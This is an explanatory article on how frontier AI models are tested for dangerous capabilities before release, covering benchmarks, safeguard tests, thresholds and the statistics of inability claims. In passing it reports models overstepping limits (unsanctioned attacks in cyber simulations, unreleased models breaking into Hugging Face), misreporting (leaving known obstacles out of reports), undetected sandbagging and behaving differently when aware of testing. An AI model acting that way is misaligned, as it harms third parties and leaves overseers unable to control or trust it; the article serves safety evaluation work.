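# Capability evaluation before the release of frontier AI models, and the domains that can be tested

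## What capability evaluation before release is

Capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when testers set it up well and try to get its best performance. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on new frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Testing before release is called pre-deployment testing. Government institutes and independent organisations also do some of it, on versions the developer provides. Most of the work covers areas where a capable model could help someone do great harm, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and how far a model could automate AI research. Developers use the results to choose safeguards and decide who gets access to the model and when.

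### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a common scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare models with one another and over time. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about research on viruses. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% of these questions correctly, excluding any it refused. The human expert baseline is 21.6%.

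Many newer tests give the model a task to carry out as an agent, which means it works towards a goal in steps, issuing commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns during a test. A checker is an automatic procedure for deciding whether the agent solved the task. Evaluators measure the computation a model uses on a task in tokens, the units in which it reads and writes text. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one.

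A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, has all of these parts. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and gave GPT-6.2 Astra a computer connected to it, but no login for the company's Windows systems. The agent had to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password. Success is easy to check because the agent either produces the right string or doesn't. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

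Those 15.4 hours are the machine's running time, which is different from a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. METR, a nonprofit research organisation that tests how well models work on their own, developed the measure.

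### Where the practice came from

Testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities took its present form in 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) argued that developers need to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, separately, whether it is inclined to use them for harm. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), from Google DeepMind, introduced a set of tests for such capabilities and ran them on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, and a model's ability to spread copies of itself and to reason about its own situation. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but did show early warning signs.

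Governments started testing models at about the same time. The British institute, AISI, dates its work to November 2023 and, according to its index of posts, began pre-deployment testing in the months before February 2024. It published its first technical results, on cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, in May 2024. By then Britain and the United States had agreed to test models jointly. Their institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

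Both institutes began as AI Safety Institutes and have continued testing through their name changes. The British one changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year, as SSTI reported, and in 2026 took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The network that links them with bodies from eight other members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, has also dropped "Safety" from its name.

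### One model from checkpoint to release

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is a good example because several of its testers have published what they did.

Developers save copies of a model's numerical parameters, called checkpoints, at successive stages of training. Tests on early checkpoints have limited value. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which represents the views of the large developers who are its members, explains that an unfinished model may do badly on a benchmark simply because it has not yet had fine-tuning, the later training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers still test during training. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of dangerous-capability tests on two partly trained snapshots of that model, on the final version, and on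 a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

The most demanding tests take place after fine-tuning and before developers add guardrails. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on types of evaluation calls them maximal capability evaluations because they aim to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Evaluators work on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra training and a computing budget to bring out the model's best performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published on release day, groups the company's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The card also has a chapter on internal deployment. A company's staff can start using a model well before its public release, so some pre-release tests may take place after the model is already in use.

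SecureBio received access on 26 October, 22 days before release. OpenAI gave it several versions of one checkpoint that differed only in their safeguards:

- a version without the biological classifiers, which are separate programs that watch a conversation and block dangerous exchanges;
- a "railfree" version, never meant for the public, that also lacked the model's own trained refusals in biology;
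- versions with the full safeguards of the public product.

SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, while SecureBio kept control of the methods.

AISI, too, tested a version that ordinary users never get. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results with the cyber safeguards switched off. AISI published these results on 1 December, two weeks after release. But it had tested a pre-release version, according to an OpenAI statement in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

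AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, the institute adds tests with tailored elicitation and some expert probing, which take another week or two. The top tier involves full expert red-teaming (skilled people deliberately attacking or misusing the model) and sometimes studies of human users, and can take several weeks. The whole sequence would not have fitted into the three weeks between SecureBio's first access and the launch.

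### The outside testers

CAISSI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does in the United States roughly what AISI does in Britain. Its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, giving priority to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). Its first partnerships, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By that month the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers had frequently supplied versions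 with safeguards reduced or removed (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026).

Access is voluntary in Britain too, and it has not always been secure. For a time the Trump administration asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, but it has since withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

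The independent evaluators are smaller and more specialised. SecureBio focuses on biology, METR on autonomous work, and Apollo Research on deceptive behaviour in models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, names Apollo Research and AISI as outside evaluators.

Outside evaluators have no product to sell and may find abilities that the developer missed. A government body can also draw on classified knowledge of real threats. But in 2024, AISI considered the science too young for an outside evaluation, including its own, to certify that a system is safe.

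### Propensity, safeguards and uplift

Three other kinds of test often appear in the same documents as capability evaluations, and people easily mix them up.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do unprompted, rather than what it is able to do. For example, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding in the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The test measures how often the model mentions obstacles that it is able to report.

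Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections hold. Evaluators need different versions of the model to measure its ability to do a task and its readiness to refuse. SecureBio, for example, has a set of tasks in which an agent tries to get dangerous genetic sequences past the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on these tasks, which is a measure of its capability. In the safeguard test, the version that lacked only the classifiers refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

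A single exercise can also test both a model's capability and its tendency to refuse. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary ability, and the fully trained version refused. The refusals alone would not have shown whether the model lacked the ability or was only refusing to use it.

Human uplift studies measure how much better people do with a model than with the other means available. In a biology example from the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, one group gets a frontier model and another gets only web search. Both attempt steps of a laboratory protocol needed to make a pathogen, and the difference in their success is the uplift. Such studies are slow and hard to design, and the tasks must be informative about misuse without being harmful themselves. The method is still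 unsettled enough that in November 2026 NIST, the American standards body, released draft guidance for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which "SI" stands for super intelligence.

People also use the word "uplift" loosely. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes how Scale AI presented its chemistry benchmark, DualChem, partly as a way to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The best models answer about 67% of DualChem's 600 questions correctly. But a benchmark like this tests only models and has no control group. It can suggest that a novice would get useful answers, but only a study with novices can show how much better they would do.

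### How thresholds connect tests to safeguards

Several developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks in which they commit in advance to capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which they say stronger safeguards are required. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. If tests indicate that a model has reached the threshold, some frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards. Others call for the developer to then assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In both cases the threshold refers to what the model can do without safeguards, which is why so many testers ask for versions with the safeguards removed.

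OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and the GPT-6.2 system card lists separate biological tests for each. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk of serious misaligned behaviour by the model.

Developers can use several methods to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Frontier Model Forum describes a rough order for using them. The method that takes the fewest resources is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can infer that it is acceptable too, provided the earlier judgement was sound. Anthropic reasoned partly in this way about Opus 4.8, which it judged not to advance the frontier beyond its most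 capable model.

When comparison can't settle the matter, evaluators look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts believe would-be attackers lack and would need to cause serious harm. In biology, the usual example is practical laboratory skill. If the model can't supply that skill, the developer concludes that the danger is still limited, which is only sound if the experts picked the right bottleneck. The most expensive method avoids that assumption by simulating a large part of the attack. Novices work through a harmless substitute for it, some with the model and some without.

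Results from all of these methods need further argument to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, because frameworks define thresholds in terms of people and the harm they might do, while most tests measure performance on tasks. In 2024, AISI described it as a long-term ambition for evaluators to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. In the meantime it relied on risk modelling, which traces step by step how a capability could lead to real damage, and it held that nobody can turn evaluation results into an assessment of risk without it.

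## The case for measuring capabilities before release

Most software companies release a product and then fix the faults that users report. The case for treating frontier models differently, and measuring what they can do first, rests on five claims:

1. Some severe harms can happen only if the model has a particular capability.
2. Release is costly to reverse. Nobody can recall a model whose weights (its numerical parameters) are public, and withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's own servers undoes only part of the damage.
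3. Developers can't reliably work out what a new model can do from the computing power they spent on training it, or from earlier models.
4. Tests can detect a dangerous capability in time.
5. The result can change what people do.

If all five hold, a developer that tests before release can prevent harm that it would otherwise discover too late. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, relied on part of this argument. Its abstract states that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and that it is difficult to prevent misuse of a deployed model or to stop capabilities from spreading. Evidence since then supports most of the argument, but the assumption that the danger begins with release is its weakest part.

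### Capability does not settle behaviour

A model that can't find unknown flaws in well-defended software can't carry out an attack that depends on finding one, whoever asks and however badly its safeguards fail. For harm that needs a capability, the probability is a product:

P(harm) = P(capable) × P(attempt | capable) × P(success | attempt, capable)

The attempt may come from a user or from the model acting on its own. A capability test gives information about the first factor. If that factor is zero, the other two don't matter, which is why evaluators care so much about showing that a model can't do something. If it is close to one, the risk depends on the other two.

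The formula covers only some harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also counts biased outputs, which a model can produce without any rare skill, among the risks of frontier AI.

Capabilities are worth measuring even if later factors such as safeguards matter more, because what a model can do limits the harm once an attacker gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and on how they test them. That is true as long as the safeguards hold. But *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, in The Indian Express, reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that its red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's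 newest chatbot in about six hours.

The model's own conduct is harder to deal with, because two models can differ in what they attempt as well as in what they can do. In September 2026, AISI ran simulations with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned attack actions against targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

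In OpenAI's own comparison, by contrast, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI ran both models through a simulation of its staff's coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports 34 flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, or about one in every 1,600, and 73 for Sol. However, Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

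Both results can be right, because ordinary coding work and a cyber exercise with the classifiers off are very different settings. AISI's figure also counts attacks that the model completed, so it depends on both the model's inclination to attack and its ability to succeed. Astra may have tried more often than Sol, finished more of what it tried, or both. Nobody could have predicted either result from Astra's capability scores alone, but those scores do show how much damage an attempt could do, which is enough to support the first claim.

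### How far developers can reverse a release

The case for measuring capabilities before release is clearest for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model, patch it or monitor its use. Any protection has to be in the weights already, and it may not last. In October 2026, AISI assessed one such protection for open-weight protein models, filtering dangerous material out of their training data. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A developer testing a model before publishing its weights therefore has to consider what other people could later train it to do.

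By contrast, the developer of a hosted model can switch off the service, and outsiders can then do no further harm with the model. But they keep whatever they have already got from it, such as a working exploit.

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues against the emphasis on release. It compares pre-deployment testing with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products that mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful model can endanger people who don't use it while it is still inside the company, because thieves may steal its weights, employees may secretly misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps even during training.

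METR adds that training is much less reversible than release. A company that hosts its model can end the risks of public access or internal use by shutting off that access or use. But if it stops a training run, the weights still exist, and someone could steal them unless security is strong.

In the summer of 2026, there were real cases of AI models causing harm before release. In one, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares this to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground. Developers also now give their internal models a lot of work. The same article reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in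 six months. A model that secretly sabotaged such work could affect its successors well before any launch.

### Testing by stage of development

AISI and OpenAI have since moved towards METR's position. On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge during development. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next.

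OpenAI changes its safeguards as a model moves from training to internal use. During training, OpenAI is least sure of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), so it relies on isolation and monitoring and trains frontier models without live internet access. It also tests this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. In internal use, employees can connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then has to depend more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

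Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model at the High capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from graded results. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration for now.

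American agencies have given similar advice. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary guidance from October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance recommends a structured risk assessment before training runs, evaluations and deployments. Evaluations need one because a test can cause a real incident.

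Outside evaluators have been slower to gain internal access, since they depend on what the companies let them see. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, they have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern models internally. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the four can access checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment, and that METR's work will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised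 in September.

The table sets out what a developer can decide at each stage, and what it can still undo.

| Stage | Who can reach the model | What test results can decide | What stopping undoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The research team, and thieves if security fails | Whether to continue the run, and under what isolation | Further training, but the weights remain |
| Internal use | Employees and the company's own agents | Who may use the model, and with which tools | Further use, but not earlier sabotage or leaks |
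| Hosted release | Customers and the public | Safeguards, access and timing | Further use, but not what users already have |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with a copy | Whether to publish the weights | Nothing that matters, because copies stay in circulation |

Release is still the decisive moment for misuse by outsiders. A company can vet and watch its staff but not millions of customers, and it can't take back open weights once they are released. For theft, sabotage and loss of control over a model, a test just before launch comes too late. METR accepts that such a test is useful against misuse by outsiders, and calls pre-deployment testing "likely a necessary measure". Its first recommendation is to test capabilities more and earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

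A low score from an unfinished model is weak evidence that the finished model will also score low, so developers have to repeat the tests as training continues. They also have a reason to want forecasts of later scores.

### Why forecasts can't replace tests

If developers could calculate a model's capabilities in advance, they could decide on safeguards without testing. The nearest thing to such a calculation uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens:

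perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(each token | the tokens before it) )

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computation in training, which makes it a convenient gauge of general progress. OpenAI has proposed using it with other evaluations to set shared limits on capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

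OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those gains can be large, because a model that spends more tokens on a problem may solve it without getting better at predicting text. An average over all kinds of text is also a poor guide to a rare skill such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. And outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

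Earlier models are a better guide to a new model's capabilities than perplexity is, but they can still mislead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a significant increase in cyber capability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript in web browsers. Astra again did much better than Sol and used far fewer tokens. A developer that based Astra's safeguards on Sol's results would have made them too weak.

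A big jump may still be predictable, though. Someone who had plotted the scores of several earlier models might have come close to predicting Astra's. METR wants developers to try such forecasts, and cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto on predicting performance from existing models. But forecasters need measured scores to fit their curves, and later scores to check their predictions. With better forecasts, developers would know when to test and what to look for.

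Forecasts would also leave out much of what happens after training. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, a frontier system's capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the other systems it works with. One set of weights can therefore have different abilities in different products, even though its training compute is the same in all of them. Forecasts are still useful for deciding which systems to test. In its first year, AISI picked systems it judged likely to match or surpass the state of the art, and then measured them.

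### Whether the tests come in time

A test has to find the capability early enough. Whether it will find the capability at all is uncertain, especially since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without their monitors detecting it. Whether the test comes early enough is easier to judge.

OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and released the model on 3 September. Between those dates, it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, so the result came early enough to help OpenAI prepare the release. The result was less timely by the standard METR proposes, because the break-in at Hugging Face had already happened in July.

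Outside testers also need the developer to give them access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave AISI access to its model Mythos, and the institute published its findings six days after the announcement, while the model was still closed to the public. But according to an AISI letter from September, cited in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. By October, AISI was testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume such access is permanent. Without access, the fourth claim can fail even if the tests are good.

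### Whether the results change anything

Test results have changed what companies do. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes this to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. The incident may well have mattered more than the evidence about Astra, so Mythos is a clearer example. Anthropic kept that model from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks.

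The safety frameworks also commit companies to act on the results of their evaluations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published a framework, out of twenty that have promised to since May 2024.

The objection is that competition can override these reasons for testing. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that each week of delay gives rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. She notes that OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. She also claims that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

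That example concerns a test of behaviour. Astra often recognised that it was being tested, so its good conduct proved little. The capability result was clearer, and OpenAI responded with tighter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and closer monitoring, but still released the model. The record so far supports a modest version of the fifth claim. When a test clearly finds a dangerous capability, developers change the safeguards, sometimes change the release date, and occasionally withhold the model from the public. Commercial pressure can easily override an inconclusive finding.

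### What defenders and harmless models gain

Testing has benefits even when the developer goes on to release the model. While running the V8 test, Astra discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can then repair them before an attacker with a similar model finds them. AISI passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. It also works with Britain's security agencies to prepare for new threats. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists international counterparts among those who use the findings.

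The wider public can prepare too. METR gives the example of image generators that can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. People who know that such a model exists can be suitably distrustful of pictures, which makes them harder to fool. METR doesn't think developers should announce every capability immediately, and compares this to how researchers responsibly report newly found software flaws without publishing them right away.

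Tests can also show that a model doesn't need extra safeguards, which is valuable because safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security. For training and evaluations with tools, OpenAI requires this monitoring only for models at least as capable as Sol, and a developer can't set such a threshold without measuring capabilities.

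An example with invented numbers shows how much testing can matter. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous capability, and releasing such a model with ordinary safeguards does 100 units of harm on average. Strong safeguards prevent all of that harm but impose a loss of 5 units on every model they are applied to. Without testing, a developer should use strong safeguards on every model, because the average loss is then 5, compared with 10 under ordinary safeguards. With a perfect test, the developer can use strong safeguards only on the one model in ten that needs them, which reduces the average loss to 0.5 by avoiding needless restrictions on the other nine.

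If the capability is rarer, the benefit of testing comes instead from preventing harm. When one model in a hundred is dangerous, a developer that doesn't test does better to release everything with ordinary safeguards, at an average cost of 1. A perfect test cuts this to 0.05.

Real tests miss some dangerous models. If one model in ten is dangerous, as before, and the test misses half of the dangerous ones, the average loss is 5.25, slightly worse than protecting every model without testing. The two approaches break even at a miss rate of about 47%. If the possible harm is 1,000 units instead of 100, the break-even rate drops to about 4.5%, and a developer whose test misses more than that should protect every model, whatever the test finds.

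## What a high or a low score shows

A test misses a dangerous model when the model fails at something it could have done in a better set-up. Evaluators make this mistake more easily than the opposite one because a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a test network once has shown that it can break into that network, whereas a failure shows only that this version of the model didn't manage it this time with these tools, instructions and amount of computation.

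A model can do a task if it succeeds in at least one realistic set-up, so one success is enough to show the capability. Failures don't prove that it can't do the task, because testers have tried only a few realistic set-ups and it might succeed in another.

A success shows that a model has a capability only if it is genuine. The model may have cheated, seen the answer in training, or guessed. Guessing is fairly easy to guard against. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, left multiple-choice questions out of one benchmark because a model with many tries could work through the options. In part of its analysis, the study also counted a task as solved only if the model solved it in at least two of its runs.

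A genuine success proves only that the model can do the task in the test. A model that solves a simplified hacking puzzle may not be able to attack a well-defended company, and concluding that it can requires further evidence.

### What an inability claim assumes

An inability claim is a conclusion, drawn from failed attempts, that a model can't do something. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the inability argument as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

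*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps of such an argument for cyberattacks. The paper, from GovAI and AISI, was meant to make explicit what developers were already assuming when they relied on evaluations. The argument starts with a way harm could happen. In the paper's example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.

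Evaluators then choose proxy tasks, which they can run safely and which should predict success in the real attack. In this case, the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. The evaluators set a passing score that reflects what an apprentice could do. If the model scores below it, they conclude that the model can't give a non-expert an apprentice's abilities. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest kinds of attack, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

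The conclusion follows only if four conditions hold:

1. The tasks are relevant, so that failing them really does imply failing at the attack.
2. The elicitation is strong enough to bring out what the attacker could bring out.
3. The model has had enough attempts.
4. The model isn't sandbagging, which means performing below its ability during the test.

Deciding which tasks are relevant depends partly on expert judgement, and the experts may have an interest in the result. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure to release a model could tempt evaluators to pick tasks it does badly on, and they suggest outside review of the choice. The passing score is also uncertain. Ideally, it comes from experiments with people at different skill levels, but volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

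The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough for an unskilled one. For a sophisticated one, evaluators should give the model tools and agent software, fine-tune it on relevant examples, and keep improving the set-up on practice tasks until further work brings little improvement. Even then, a state might have a private collection of software vulnerabilities that makes better training material than anything the evaluators have. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose setting the threshold conservatively, so that a somewhat better result in the real world doesn't immediately mean danger.

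### How much a run of failures rules out

The number of attempts matters more than most people would guess. Suppose a model has the same probability p of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

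With ten attempts, this gives about 0.26, so a model that failed all ten could still have a success rate of up to about 26%. Such a model would be very useful to an attacker who can keep trying, as the last column of the table shows.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
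| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |

A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A tester who gives the same model ten attempts will see no success about 35% of the time.

McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each condition. Five runs per task is reasonable for estimating an average over a hundred tasks, because the errors on single tasks partly cancel out. But five failures on one task are weak evidence that a model can't do it, since they leave an upper bound of 45% on its success rate.

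The assumption of independence can also fail. Two models can have the same average score of 50% on a benchmark but benefit differently from extra attempts. If one model solves every task half the time, it will solve nearly all of them when given ten attempts at each. If the other always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest, extra attempts add nothing. Evaluators can distinguish the two only by looking at the results for individual tasks.

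Real benchmarks lie somewhere between these extremes. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together used the same number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, the score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, also finds that making a run longer has a different effect from making more runs, so testers can't make up for short runs just by repeating them.

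### How much computation the model may use

McFadyen and colleagues studied long runs directly. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They added existing AISI data from two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models.

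In the study's deliberately simple set-up, models had far more tokens than usual and could submit up to 999 answers in a run. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with its own summary, a technique called compaction. In half of the new runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. The table shows how much the average score rose when the token budget increased from the usual amount (or the top of the usual range) to the study's larger one.

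| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

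The FrontierMath estimate is rough because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small largely because evaluators already allow long runs on them. AISI's companion article, *More compute, more capability*, reports that performance on those benchmarks rose by about 25% when the token budget increased from 1 million to 10 million. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stayed flat even though the usual budget is tiny. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

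The effect was strong on cyber tasks, which allow this kind of checking. On AISI's suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget reached 10 million tokens.

The token budget also changes estimates of the time horizon, which AISI measures at an 80% success rate for its cyber tasks. For frontier models, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens.

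When an evaluator limits the number of tokens, agents run out first on the longest tasks, and the result looks like a lack of skill. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

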